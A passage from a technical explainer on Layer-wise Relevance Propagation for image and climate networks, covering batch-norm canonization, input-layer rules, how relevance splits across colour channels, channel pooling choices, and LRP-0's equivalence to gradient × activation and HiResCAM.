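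Even with γ = 1000, LRP-γ was less stable than the plain squared gradient in a test by Binder and colleagues. They made random copies of each image with altered colours and lighting, averaged the maps over 25 copies, repeated this with 25 fresh copies and measured how far apart the two averages were. After they rescaled the averages to the same overall size, those of the gradient were only 0.2 to 0.3 times as far apart as those of LRP-γ. They were 2.0 to 3.8 times as far apart as those of z⁺, depending on the network.

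This is surprising, because γ = 1000 and z⁺ give nearly the same result for the neuron in the table above. The likely reason is that a few neurons with denominators near zero are enough to spoil a map. Binder and colleagues' lifted-γ, which tunes γ automatically, raised the ratio back to between 1.7 and 3.5. The results for plain LRP-γ also changed a good deal between the preprint and the conference version. For EfficientNet with added noise and no rescaling, the ratio for γ = 1000 fell from about 2,200 to 0.9, which is another reason not to rely on any single number here.

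### Batch normalisation

Many networks after VGG-16 contain batch normalisation layers. In a trained network, such a layer subtracts a stored mean from each feature channel, multiplies the result by one constant and adds another. It isn't obvious how to apply the rules above to this layer, because the subtracted mean isn't the contribution of any input.

The usual solution is to remove the layer before running LRP. Two consecutive linear steps are equivalent to one, so the neighbouring convolutional or fully connected layer can absorb the constants into its weights and bias. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (Pahde, 2023) calls this canonization. The class scores stay the same, and LRP has rules for all the remaining layers. Samek and colleagues recommend this procedure, and Binder and colleagues assume it in their proofs.

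Folding a batch normalisation layer into a neuron can change the relevance even though the scores stay the same. Suppose the layer subtracts 1 from the example neuron's value of 1.5, doubles the result and adds 0.5, which gives 1.5 again. Folding this into the neuron turns the weights (1, −0.5) into (2, −1) and creates a bias of −1.5. LRP-0 then assigns 4 and −1 to the inputs and −1.5 to the bias. Passing the relevance straight through the normalisation layer, as at a ReLU, would have given the inputs 2 and −0.5. The z⁺ rule gives them 1.5 and 0 either way. More generally, two networks that compute the same function can get different LRP maps, a known objection that *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) repeats.

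### "LRP" names a family

Describing a method only as "LRP" leaves out most of it. Readers also need to know which rule applied at which depth, the values of ε and γ, the rule for the step to the pixels, and how batch normalisation and biases were treated. For example, Binder and colleagues set biases to zero in the backward pass of their αβ maps but kept them in the forward pass.

Papers define the parameters differently. Samek and colleagues require α − β = 1, while Kohlbrenner and colleagues write the same rule with a plus sign and require α + β = 1, so β = 1 in one paper is β = −1 in the other. Binder and colleagues drop α and call z⁺ "LRP-β with β = 0". The settings also vary widely. Zimmermann (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, compares new methods on VGG-16 with an LRP baseline labelled γ = 0.25, while the lowest value in Binder and colleagues' stability tests is 400 times larger, at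 γ = 100. In the example neuron, γ = 0.25 gives 1.875 and −0.375, fairly close to LRP-0, whereas γ = 100 gives almost the same result as z⁺. Both choices may suit their networks, but results with one are weak evidence about the other.

Pahde notes that people often neglect to search for good parameters, which can make a method look worse than it is. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) adds rules for basic operations such as additions and multiplications instead of whole layers, 47 of them so far, so that LRP can run on a new network without anyone writing rules for its particular layers.

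## What do the separate red, green and blue values mean?

LRP gives each pixel a red, a green and a blue value. How it divides relevance among the three depends heavily on the input-layer rule, which governs the last step, from the first convolutional layer to the image. For the same network and pixel, one rule can give green a negative value and another a large positive one, so interpreting a colour value requires knowing which rule produced it.

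### Rules for the last step

The z⁺ and LRP-γ rules assume non-negative inputs, but pixel values are often negative because many classifiers subtract an average from each colour before the first layer. The z⁺ rule can use either the positive part of each product, (x_j w_jk)⁺, or the positive part of each weight, x_j · w_jk⁺. The two versions agree for non-negative inputs, but for a pixel value of −0.4 and a weight of 0.5, the first gives 0 and the second gives −0.2. The second version can therefore return negative relevance at the image, even though the rule is intended to return only positive relevance.

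Samek and colleagues recommend the w² rule or the box rule (also written zB) for the first layer. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, derived both by comparing the actual pixel values with nearby values at which the neuron's output would be zero. The w² rule takes the nearest such values, even if no real pixel could have them. The box rule stays within the range that a pixel can take, from a lowest value l to a highest value h. Together with the flat rule, which divides relevance equally, the formulas are:

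flat: R_j = Σ_k (1/n) · R_k

w²: R_j = Σ_k [ w_jk² / Σ_m w_mk² ] · R_k

box: R_j = Σ_k [ (x_j w_jk − l_j w_jk⁺ − h_j w_jk⁻) / Σ_m (x_m w_mk − l_m w_mk⁺ − h_m w_mk⁻) ] · R_k

Here n is the number of inputs to a neuron, and a superscript minus replaces positive values with zero. The sums over m cover all inputs but leave out the bias.

In the box rule, the numerator is (x − l) · w when the weight is positive and (h − x) · |w| when it is negative. A colour channel therefore receives relevance for a high value when high values increase the neuron's activation, and for a low value when high values decrease it. Neither numerator can be negative as long as the pixel value lies between l and h.

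### One red pixel under five rules

In this example, a first-layer neuron's input is a single pixel with red, green and blue values of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. The neuron's weights are 1, −1 and 0.5, and it has no bias, so its value is 0.9 − 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.75. We assume its relevance is also 0.75. The last column gives the colour each rule compares the pixel with.

| Rule | Red | Green | Blue | Comparison colour |
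|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.05 | (0, 0, 0) |
| z⁺ | 0.711 | 0 | 0.039 | (0.189, 0.2, 0.021) |
| Flat | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | none |
| w² | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.083 | (0.567, 0.533, −0.067) |
| Box, from 0 to 1 | 0.386 | 0.343 | 0.021 | (0.514, 0.543, 0.057) |

Every row adds up to 0.75, apart from rounding. The rules differ most on green. LRP-0 compares the pixel with black, which has no green, so the pixel's small amount of green lowers the neuron's value. The box rule compares it with a dull yellow, which has more green than the pixel, so the pixel's lack of green raises the value. A high green relevance can therefore mean that green was absent. Using the three box relevances directly as red, green and blue light would turn this red pixel dark yellow.

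The neuron in the example responds to a contrast, roughly "more red than green". There is no single right way to divide the credit between the presence of red and the absence of green, and each rule divides it by convention.

The flat rule's split between red, green and blue carries no information about the network. A pixel's three colour channels belong to the same first-layer windows, so they receive equal shares from every neuron and always end up with identical values. The rule still works well for localisation. The composite that came first in Kohlbrenner and colleagues' comparison of object boxes used it at the pixels, so the best maps in that test gave no information about how the network used colour.

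With the w² rule, the split does depend on the network, but not directly on the pixel's colour. The neuron above divides its relevance in the proportions 4 : 4 : 1 whether the pixel is red, green or black. The image affects the values only by determining which neurons have relevance to pass on. The values therefore show which colours the relevant kernels are sensitive to, but not whether the pixel contained those colours or whether they helped.

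### More than one pixel in view

A real first-layer neuron takes input from several pixels, so the choice of rule also affects how relevance is divided between locations. Suppose the neuron also takes input from a black pixel beside the red one, with the same three weights. The black pixel contributes nothing, so the neuron's value is still 0.75. LRP-0 and z⁺ leave all of the relevance on the red pixel. The flat and w² rules give each pixel 0.375. The box rule gives 0.477 to the red pixel and 0.273 to the black one. The black pixel's relevance is all in the green channel, because the pixel has none of the green that would lower the neuron's value.

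The size of the first layer's windows limits how far the choice of rule can move relevance. In VGG-16, these windows are 3 × 3 pixels, so the rule can change the colours completely but can blur or sharpen the heatmap only slightly. In AlexNet, they are 11 × 11 pixels, so the rule can also shift relevance across small objects.

Montavon and colleagues tested the extreme case, a network whose 400 hidden neurons each take the entire image as input. Each greyscale image showed two handwritten digits side by side, and the network had to detect a digit from 0 to 3 next to a distractor from 4 to 9. Pixel values ran from −0.5 for black to 1.5 for white, and the box rule used these two values as its bounds. Both rules gave blurred maps, but the box rule's maps followed the digits well, while the w² rule's didn't quite line up with them. The w² rule gives a pixel the same share of a neuron's relevance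 whether or not a stroke passes through it, so one would expect it to do worse.

### Moving the zero

The colour split can also change when the network's behaviour doesn't. Subtracting 0.5 from each colour of the red pixel gives 0.4, −0.3 and −0.4. The weighted sum falls to 0.5, and a bias of 0.25 brings it back to 0.75. The same bias compensates for every other pixel, so the neuron's output stays the same for every image. But LRP-0 now assigns 0.4 to red, 0.3 to green and −0.2 to blue, and the remaining 0.25 goes to the bias. Green now counts as evidence for instead of against, and blue as evidence against instead of for.

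This happens because LRP-0 always compares the input with zero, which used to mean black and now means mid-grey. Compared with mid-grey, the pixel has more red and less green, which both raise the neuron's output, and less blue, which lowers it. The 0.25 assigned to the bias is what the neuron would output for a mid-grey pixel. Both splits are correct, each for its own reference colour.

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, treat this as a failure of the methods. They argue that a method should satisfy "input invariance", meaning that a change to the input that doesn't affect the model shouldn't affect the attribution. They trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. Then they built a second network for the same digits with values from −1 to 0, keeping the weights and adjusting the first-layer biases so that all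 outputs matched. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation gave the same maps for both networks, but gradient × input and LRP with zero as its reference gave different maps. Zero is the black background in the first network's inputs and the white stroke of the digit in the second's.

Kindermans and colleagues also made the gradient × input map for one chosen digit show a hand-drawn cat. Since gradient × input multiplies each gradient by the pixel value, they could work backwards to find a constant pattern that, when added to every image, would give that map any form they wanted. They limited the pattern to values between −0.3 and 0.3 so that the digit stayed visible, and again adjusted the biases. The maps from LRP with a zero reference and from integrated gradients also showed the cat. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a reference image to the actual one and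 multiplies the average by the difference between the two.

For heatmaps of photographs, the demonstration mainly shows a risk of deliberate manipulation, because ordinary pipelines don't add a drawing of a cat to their inputs. But pipelines routinely subtract a constant from each colour, and two teams that subtract different constants can get different LRP-0 colour splits from networks that behave identically.

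### Choosing a reference on purpose

One reply is that every attribution is relative to a reference, so the reference should be chosen explicitly and not change by accident. The box rule allows this, because its numerators depend only on how far a pixel lies from its bounds. Subtracting 0.5 from both the pixel values and the bounds leaves the results at 0.386, 0.343 and 0.021. If someone shifts the pixel values but leaves the bounds at 0 and 1, the rule returns 0.2, 0.65 and −0.1. The negative value is a sign of the mistake, since correct bounds can't produce one when the incoming relevance is positive.

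The bounds apply to the preprocessed pixel values. *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision* applies LRP to VGG-19 with first-layer bounds of −1.99 and 2.44, so preprocessing evidently included both a subtraction and a rescaling. When the preprocessing uses different constants for red, green and blue, each colour needs its own pair of bounds.

Kindermans and colleagues found the same dependence on details with integrated gradients. With a black reference image, the method gave the same attributions after the input range changed from 0–1 to −1–0, because they took "black" to be the lowest value in the shifted data. The attributions did change when they added a checkerboard pattern, because black no longer had the same value at every pixel. Only PatternAttribution, which some of the same researchers had developed, passed all of their tests. It derives its reference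 from how the inputs vary together across the training data, which adding a constant to every image doesn't affect. They note that normalising the data to undo the shift would fix many of the other methods, but they don't consider this a general solution.

If the preprocessing halves all red values and the network doubles its red weights, the neuron's output is again unchanged. The LRP-0 split also stays the same, as does the box split if the red bounds are halved too. But the w² split changes from 0.333, 0.333 and 0.083 to 0.571, 0.143 and 0.036, because the weights are now 2, −1 and 0.5. Shifts, by contrast, change the LRP-0 split but not the w² split. The box rule is the safest of the five for channel attribution because neither shifts nor rescaling change its split, which still depends on the pixel's actual colour.

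### When the channel is the real question

Few people ask about the separate red, green and blue values for a photograph, but in other fields each input channel is a different measurement. Satellite cameras record infrared bands alongside visible ones, microscopes record one image per stain, and climate researchers give a network maps of wind, pressure and temperature as separate channels. In those fields, the purpose of the analysis is often to find out which channel provided the evidence for the network's output.

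In the June 2026 preprint *Explainable AI shows that a neural network learns extratropical cyclones*, Guillaume-Castel, Li and Sobolowski trained a small convolutional network to predict heavy rain in Western Norway on the same day and each of the following six days. Its three input channels were eastward wind, northward wind and sea-level pressure on a 128 × 128 grid. They ran LRP for all 840 days of heavy rain between 1979 and 2024, using the z⁺ rule in the convolutional layers and LRP-ε in the fully connected layers.

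To locate the evidence, they added the relevance over the three channels. In 93% of the same-day predictions, they could match the strongest patch of relevance to a cyclone whose centre was within 500 km. They then averaged the maps around the cyclone centres, separately for pressure and wind. The relevance of pressure peaked at the centre, where the pressure is lowest. The combined relevance of the two wind channels lay mostly about 500 km away, ahead and to the right of the cyclone's path, where the winds are often strongest. The total over all channels would have shown only that the network relied on cyclones.

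This is a good use of the split by channel, and zero is a sensible reference because each input is the difference from the local average, so zero means normal weather at that place. But the agreement with meteorology comes partly from the method. The z⁺ rule multiplies weights by input values, so large departures from normal tend to receive more relevance, and those occur at the centre for pressure and further out for wind. The rule also appears to be used in the first layer, where inputs are negative about as often as positive. Samek and colleagues advise a different rule for such inputs.

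Grad-CAM couldn't have produced this result, because the first convolution merges wind and pressure just as it merges colours. The final convolutional layer's 16 × 16 grid is also too coarse to distinguish the centre of a cyclone from a ring 500 km away, since each cell is more than 900 km across.

Some studies report one number per channel instead of a map. *Non-local parameterization of atmospheric subgrid processes with neural networks* (2022) uses LRP on atmospheric variables at 30 heights. Both positive and negative relevance are physically meaningful there, so the study sums absolute values over the heights to keep them from cancelling, then scales the results to add up to one across all variables and air columns in a sample. *Deep Learning-Based Statistical Downscaling of Sea Surface Temperature* (2026) ranks seven input fields with SHAP, a different attribution method based on game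 theory. It averages the absolute values over the whole map for one day, 15 February 2011, during a marine heatwave off Western Australia. Both approaches show how much a channel mattered but not whether it raised or lowered the prediction.

### Correlated channels

Even with a well-chosen rule, the split between channels is hard to interpret when their values rise and fall together. They usually do in photographs, because stronger light raises red, green and blue at once. A white wall has as high a red value as a bright red door, so high relevance in the red channel doesn't show that the network responded to redness. It may have used the red channel to detect brightness.

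If a network is trained only on grey pixels, whose red, green and blue values are always equal, neurons with different colour weights can give identical outputs. For a pixel of (0.6, 0.6, 0.6), weights of (1, 0, 0), (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and (5, −2, −2) all give an output of 0.6. These neurons fit the training data equally well, and which one the network learns may depend on its random starting weights. LRP-0 assigns (0.6, 0, 0) to the channels for the first neuron, (0.2, 0.2, 0.2) for the second and (3, −1.2, −1.2) for the third, with a total of 0.6 each time. The colour in real photographs reduces this ambiguity but doesn't remove it.

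Methods that take the correlation into account can disagree sharply with those that don't. For a neuron without a ReLU, PatternAttribution gives each input a share of w_j · a_j, where

a = cov(x, y) / (wᵀ cov(x, y))

and cov(x, y) measures how each input varies with the neuron's output across the data. If the three colours vary independently and by equal amounts, this reduces to the w² rule, and the red pixel gets 0.333, 0.333 and 0.083 again. If every pair of colours has a correlation of 0.9 instead, the shares become 0.917, −0.583 and 0.417. The weights, the pixel and the neuron's output haven't changed. Green turns negative because a high output now tends to go with a bright pixel, and bright pixels contain a lot of green, which holds this neuron back.

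Climate fields raise the same difficulty, and the cause of their correlation is often known. In *Understanding Predictability of Daily Southeast U.S. Precipitation Using Explainable Machine Learning*, Pegion, Becker and Kirtman (2022) used a convolutional network to predict from six fields whether a day would be wetter or drier than usual. For confident, correct predictions of wet winter days, LRP assigned the most relevance to the height of the 850-hPa pressure surface (a measure of circulation in the lower atmosphere) and the east–west wind at that level. It assigned almost none to sea surface temperature. Yet the average sea surface temperatures on those same days showed the El Niño pattern in the tropical Pacific.

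El Niño affects winter rain in the region largely by changing the circulation, which the network also received as an input. The low relevance of ocean temperature therefore reflects which input this network used, and isn't evidence that the ocean has little influence on the rain. Pegion and colleagues say that climate factors that vary together are hard to disentangle. Switching between two LRP rules made little difference to their results, but this can't resolve the ambiguity, because both rules start from the same trained weights. Guillaume-Castel and colleagues got similar results when they replaced sea-level pressure with the height of a pressure surface higher in the atmosphere, so the channel that peaked at the cyclone's centre wasn't essential.

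An alternative to attribution is to train a separate network on each channel. *Image-based phenotyping of disaggregated cells using deep learning* did this with microscope images that combine an ordinary brightfield picture with fluorescent stains. Among the single-channel networks, the one trained on the cytoplasmic stain classified cells best, while the one trained on the nuclear stain came second to last and the one trained on brightfield came last. This measures how much usable information each channel contains on its own, not which channels the four-channel network relied on. Two channels that carry the same information would both score well even if that network used only one of them.

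## Why add up the colour channels, and what does the sum hide?

Unless they are studying how relevance is divided among the colour channels, most LRP studies add up the red, green and blue relevance at each pixel and show only the total. The argument for doing so depends on a property that many other attribution methods lack.

### From additive shares to a sum

A heatmap that shows where the evidence for a class lies, whatever its colour, needs one number per pixel, but LRP gives each pixel three relevance values, one each for red, green and blue. Because LRP conserves relevance, these values are meant to be additive shares of the class score. A pixel's share is therefore the sum of its three values, and the heatmap keeps the same total as the separate values.

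*Expresso-AI* (2026), which explains networks that diagnose depression from video, starts from the same conservation property, with an extra sum over time. Adding up the colour channels leaves 16 × 112 × 112 values per clip, one for each pixel of each frame. The argument is not specific to colour, so it would equally justify adding over frames or over a region of the face.

Adding the three channels is the only way to combine each pixel's values that preserves the total for every map. Let f be any rule that computes a pixel's heatmap value from its three channel values alone. A map of zeros has a total of 0, so f(0, 0, 0) must be 0. If one pixel has the values (r, g, b) and all the others are zero, the total is r + g + b. The other pixels contribute 0 to the heatmap, so f(r, g, b) must equal r + g + b.

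The claim that the values are meaningful shares is the weak point, since a method can conserve the total and still divide it badly. Summing the channels can't correct a bad division between locations, but it does remove the division between colours, which is largely a matter of convention. The red pixel in the earlier comparison of input-layer rules received (0.9, −0.2, 0.05) under LRP-0 and (0.386, 0.343, 0.021) under the box rule, and both add up to 0.75. Their absolute values add up to 1.15 and 0.75, so a heatmap of absolute values would change with the rule even in this one-pixel case.

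The protection has limits. Under LRP-0, subtracting 0.5 from each colour moved 0.25 of that neuron's relevance to the bias, and the pixel's sum fell to 0.5.

### Gradients are not shares

Adding a pixel's plain gradients across the colour channels doesn't give the pixel's contribution to the class score, because gradients are rates of change and not parts of that score.

The sum of the three gradients is the rate at which the score rises when all three colours rise by the same amount. If the gradients for red, green and blue are 3, −3 and 0, the sum is 0, and a small equal increase in all three colours has almost no effect on the score. But raising red by a small amount and lowering green by the same amount raises the score by six times that amount. A heatmap of summed gradients would not show this sensitivity to colour.

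People therefore usually take absolute values before combining the channels. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf say in *When Explanations Lie* (2020) that gradient maps usually show the sum of these values. In *There and Back Again* (2020), Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues define the gradient map of Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, one of the earliest of these methods, as the largest absolute value across the channels. If the gradients are 3, −3 and 0, the largest absolute value, 3, is the greatest rate of change from altering a single colour. The sum of absolute values, 6, is the greatest rate when all three colours can change together by equal amounts, each up or down. The Euclidean norm, about 4.24, is the rate along the steepest direction in colour space.

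Like LRP, integrated gradients divides a total among the pixels and their colour channels. Its values add up to the difference between the score for the image and the score for the reference image, so the sum over a pixel's channels is that pixel's share of the difference. Arras and colleagues used this equality to check their numerical approximation, and left out images where the relative error exceeded 0.01.

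*Image Classification with VGG and ResNet*, a tutorial for the Python LRP library Zennit, makes the same distinction in code. Zennit returns an attribution for each colour channel, and a separate line of code merges them. That line adds the signed values for LRP, but the absolute values for plain gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. The tutorial also draws the LRP maps on a colour scale that is symmetric around zero, so negative pixels stay visible.

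### The alternatives on two pixels

Arras and colleagues found no consensus in the literature on how to merge the channels. The main options can be compared on two pixels, P with relevance (3, −3, 0) and Q with relevance (1, 1, 1). In the formulas, r, g and b are the relevance values for red, green and blue, abs is the absolute value, and a superscript plus means that negative values are replaced with zero.

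| Pooling | Formula | P | Q | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | r + g + b | 0 | 3 | Q |
| Mean | (r + g + b) / 3 | 0 | 1 | Q |
| Sum, then positive part | (r + g + b)⁺ | 0 | 3 | Q |
| Positive parts, then sum | r⁺ + g⁺ + b⁺ | 3 | 3 | equal |
| Sum of absolute values | abs(r) + abs(g) + abs(b) | 6 | 3 | P |
| Largest value | max(r, g, b) | 3 | 1 | P |
| Largest absolute value | max(abs(r), abs(g), abs(b)) | 3 | 1 | P |
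| Euclidean norm | √(r² + g² + b²) | 4.24 | 1.73 | P |
| Squared norm | r² + g² + b² | 18 | 3 | P |
| Red alone | r | 3 | 1 | P |
| Green alone | g | −3 | 1 | Q |
| Blue alone | b | 0 | 1 | Q |

The mean is a third of the sum, so it ranks pixels in the same order as the sum. The squared norm ranks them in the same order as the Euclidean norm, but gives the largest values a larger share of the total. If P and Q were the whole image, P would hold 71% of the total under the Euclidean norm and 86% under the squared norm. This difference affects tests that measure how much of a map lies inside an object, but not tests that use only the ranking.

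The sum hides disagreement between the colours, as P shows, while absolute values and norms hide whether the pixel counted for or against the class. For example, a pixel with (−1, −1, −1) gets the same value as Q under the absolute sum, the largest absolute value and both norms.

If no relevance is negative, the sum and the absolute sum are equal at every pixel. This happens, for example, when relevance starts from a positive score and passes through the z⁺ rule in every hidden layer and the box rule at the image. The largest value and the Euclidean norm can still rank pixels differently from the sum. For pixels with channel relevances (2, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1), the sum ranks the second higher, by 3 to 2, while the other two measures rank the first higher. They give more weight to relevance concentrated in one colour, and it's hard to see why that should matter if we only want to know where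 the relevance is.

### Is P unimportant?

In the simplest network that produces P, the pixel has no contrast between red and green for the sum to hide. For example, a linear detector with weights (5, −5, 0) responds to pixels with more red than green. For a dark yellow pixel with the values (0.6, 0.6, 0), the products of weight and value are 3, −3 and 0. The detector's output is their sum, which is 0 because the pixel has equal amounts of red and green.

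The same pixel can also be stored as the average of red and green (0.6), their difference (0) and blue (0). An equivalent detector has weights of 0, 5 and 0 for these three numbers, so all three products are 0. The image and the detector's output are unchanged, but the sum of the absolute values drops from 6 to 0, while the ordinary sum is 0 in both cases. For gradient × input, the sum at a pixel stays the same under any such linear re-encoding of its colours, whereas absolute values and norms depend on the convention of storing colours as red, green and blue.

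P's colour still matters to the score. Setting the pixel's red value to zero would lower the score by 3, and setting green to zero would raise it by 3. Setting both to zero would leave the score unchanged, so the pixel contributes nothing compared with a black one, although recolouring it could change the score a good deal. The sum is therefore suited to dividing up the score, but finding pixels whose colour the network is sensitive to requires the separate channel values, or at least an unsigned map.

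In a deep network, P can also arise when the 3 for red and the −3 for green come from different neurons that respond to unrelated patterns, so that two real pieces of evidence happen to cancel. We can't distinguish this case from the yellow pixel using the three numbers alone.

Computing both the sum and the absolute sum before discarding the colours is an easy precaution. Dividing the size of the sum by the absolute sum gives 0 for P and 1 for Q. If this ratio is close to 1 at nearly every pixel with much relevance, little has cancelled and the sum hides very little disagreement between channels. If it is often close to 0, it is worth examining the colour channels separately.

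### Merging channels as a step of its own

Rebuffi and colleagues build a general account of gradient-based heatmaps around this choice. They divide a method into extraction, which produces several numbers at each location, and aggregation, which combines them into one number. Their account applies to any layer with a spatial grid, so the channels are colour channels in the input image and feature channels in the other layers.

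They get the numbers for the extraction step from a thought experiment. Insert an imaginary layer that multiplies every channel by 1 and therefore changes nothing. Then ask how a training step would alter those multipliers. The gradient for each multiplier is a sum over locations, and the term for each location is gradient × activation. If the imaginary layer adds 0 to every channel instead, the terms are plain gradients. (Rebuffi and colleagues differentiate the training loss here, where Grad-CAM differentiates the class score.)

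Several familiar methods differ only in which terms they use and how they combine them across channels. The early gradient map uses the gradients and keeps the largest absolute value. Gradient × activation multiplies each gradient by its activation and adds the products. Adding the same products and setting any negative total to zero gives Grad-CAM, provided the network ends in global average pooling.

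Rebuffi and colleagues propose NormGrad, which in its basic form multiplies the Euclidean norm of the gradients at a location by that of the activations. At a location with gradients (2, −1, 0) and activations (1, 2, 3), the channel products are 2, −2 and 0, which gradient × activation sums to 0. The early gradient map gives 2 at the same location, and NormGrad gives about 8.37. All three methods use the same backward pass.

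NormGrad gives a large value wherever the influence is strong in either direction, so its maps are less specific to one class, as Rebuffi and colleagues acknowledge. To address this, they drop the negative products before taking the norm, which gives 2 in the example.

*Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods* (2020) reports a similar problem after adding an absolute value to Grad-CAM's sum over feature channels. The altered maps showed crisp silhouettes of prominent objects, even in early layers, but the silhouettes had little to do with the predicted class. This is only indirect evidence about colours, because a hidden layer may have hundreds of channels whose values can cancel, while an image has three. Still, it is a good reason not to prefer an unsigned map just because it looks sharper.

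### Four poolings on barley grains

Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, tested the effect of pooling on photographs of barley. They trained one small convolutional network to detect pink fusarium, a fungal infection that can turn kernels pink, and another to detect skinned kernels, which have lost part of their husk. Both networks were about 96% accurate. The researchers chose these defects because detecting them depends on colour and surface structure, not the kernel's outline, so one might expect the treatment of colour to make a difference.

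For each attribution method that returned three channels, they tried the mean, the largest value, the largest absolute value and the Euclidean norm. Their norm divides by the number of channels before taking the root, which doesn't affect the ranking. The results for the mean also hold for the channel sum in any test that depends only on the order of the pixels.

Two of their tests give quite different pictures. In pixel-flipping, they replaced the highest-ranked pixels with the image's mean value and measured how far the network's probability for the class fell, over the first 20% of pixels. In the other test, they compared the maps with regions that an annotator had marked on 173 images of kernels for pink fusarium. The score, ROC-AUC, is roughly the chance that a pixel inside the marked region has a higher value than one outside it, so guessing gives 0.5. Higher is better in both tests.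 These are some of the results for pink fusarium:

| Method | Flipping, mean | Flipping, norm | ROC-AUC, mean | ROC-AUC, norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.697 | 0.307 | 0.731 | 0.956 |
| Gradient × input | 0.738 | 0.349 | 0.756 | 0.973 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.100 | 0.432 | 0.787 | 0.979 |
| LRP, z⁺ with flat rule | 0.446 | 0.409 | 0.965 | 0.982 |
| LRP, γ = 0.25 with box rule | 0.492 | 0.387 | 0.848 | 0.983 |
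| LRP, α2β1 with flat rule | 0.391 | 0.391 | 0.825 | 0.980 |

The choice of pooling can reverse a comparison between methods, so a paper that reports only one pooling could reach either conclusion. With the mean, plain gradients did far better than guided backpropagation in pixel-flipping, scoring 0.697 to 0.100. With the norm, plain gradients did worse, scoring 0.307 to 0.432.

Which pooling is better also depends on the test. For gradient × input, the mean did much better in pixel-flipping but much worse against the annotations. The mean's large advantage in pixel-flipping disappeared for plain gradients on the other defect, skinned kernels, where the scores were 0.519 with the mean and 0.548 with the norm.

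Tětková and colleagues conclude that no pooling method is best overall, but that the norm gives the highest ROC-AUC. This doesn't prove that the norm merges colours better, because the gain can come from dropping the sign. The flat rule, used in two of the LRP variants, gives a pixel's three colours identical values. The mean therefore equals the largest value, and both the largest absolute value and this study's norm equal the mean without its sign. So for α2β1 with the flat rule, the rise from 0.825 to 0.980 must come entirely from dropping the sign.

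The likely reason is that Tětková and colleagues masked everything around the kernel, while the annotated regions lie on the kernel. If the masked area has little relevance of either sign, a kernel pixel with strongly negative relevance ranks below the masked area in a signed map and above it in an unsigned one. The unsigned map then scores higher for separating kernel from background, regardless of how well it locates the defect.

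Tětková and colleagues describe LRP with z⁺ and the flat rule as robust to the type of pooling. Part of this apparent strength comes from the flat rule, which gives the colour channels at each location equal relevance, so their mean and largest value are the same. The small change under the norm, from 0.965 to 0.982, is more informative because it suggests that negative relevance had little effect on the ranking.

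Some tests can't use signed maps. Tětková and colleagues left the mean and the largest value out of their test of how much relevance falls inside the annotations, because that measure requires non-negative values. Arras and colleagues also required non-negative heatmaps, and reported each method's results with whichever of ten poolings scored best. For practical use, Tětková and colleagues recommend instead choosing a pooling first, for what it means, and then looking for an attribution method that performs well with it.

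## Do the two methods still differ when applied at the same layer?

Most comparisons of Grad-CAM with LRP apply the two methods at different layers, which mixes the effect of the formula with the effect of depth. LRP assigns relevance at every layer as it works back to the pixels, so one can stop it at the final convolutional layer, where Grad-CAM works, and sum the relevance over the feature channels there. With LRP-0, and if the layers that follow are simple enough, the result is exactly the map that Grad-CAM computes before it sets negative values to zero.

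### LRP-0 as gradient × activation

In a ReLU network, LRP-0 gives every activation a relevance equal to the activation times its gradient. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues derived this in *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) by showing that the denominators in the LRP formula cancel from one layer to the next.

Write z_k for the value of neuron k before the ReLU and g_k for the gradient of the class score with respect to z_k. Suppose the neuron's relevance is z_k · g_k. This is certainly true at the output, where the relevance is the class score and the gradient of the score with respect to itself is 1. LRP-0 then gives input j

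R_j = Σ_k (a_j w_jk / z_k) · z_k g_k = a_j · Σ_k w_jk g_k

By the chain rule, the last sum is the gradient of the class score with respect to a_j, so R_j is gradient × activation. If input j comes from an active ReLU, its activation equals its value before the ReLU, and the ReLU's slope is 1. If the ReLU was inactive, the activation and the relevance are both zero. Either way, the relevance again has the form z · g, so the same step works for the next layer down. It also works for max pooling, because the largest input receives all of the gradient and relevance.

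The cancellation works with a nonzero bias only if the denominator z_k includes the bias, so that the bias receives a share of the relevance. In the earlier neuron with a bias of 0.5 and a relevance of 2, LRP-0 gave the inputs 2 and −0.5, which equal gradient × activation, and assigned the remaining 0.5 to the bias. A version of the rule without the bias in the denominator gives the inputs 2.67 and −0.67. These add up to the full 2, but they no longer equal gradient × activation.

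With LRP-ε, the cancellation is incomplete and leaves a factor of z_k / (z_k + ε) at each active neuron. The rule therefore amounts to gradient × activation with the gradient reduced, most strongly at neurons that are barely active. For ε = 0.5, the factor is 0.75 at a neuron with the value 1.5 and 0.17 at one with the value 0.1. *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) rewrites LRP-ε in a similar way to explain why it worked better than LRP-0 as a training target.

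In their work on language models, Arras and colleagues point out that the equality lets one compute LRP-0 as gradient × input, which involves no division and so needs no stabiliser.

For other activation functions, the equality usually doesn't hold. In *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) proved that LRP-ε multiplies the input by a modified gradient, in which the ratio of a function's output to its input replaces its slope. For an active ReLU, the ratio and the slope are both 1. The sigmoid, an S-shaped function, equals 0.5 at zero, so for an input of 0.01 the ratio is about 50, while the slope is about 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP-ε did not give meaningful maps in networks with sigmoids.

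### Where HiResCAM and Grad-CAM coincide

Adding gradient × activation over the feature channels of the final convolutional layer gives one value per location:

H(i, j) = Σ_k A_k(i, j) · ∂Y/∂A_k(i, j)

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, call this map HiResCAM. Like Grad-CAM, it normally goes through a ReLU before display. The only difference is that Grad-CAM averages each channel's gradient over all locations before multiplying, whereas HiResCAM uses the gradient at each location. (The same map has other names as well: Rebuffi and colleagues call it linear approximation.)

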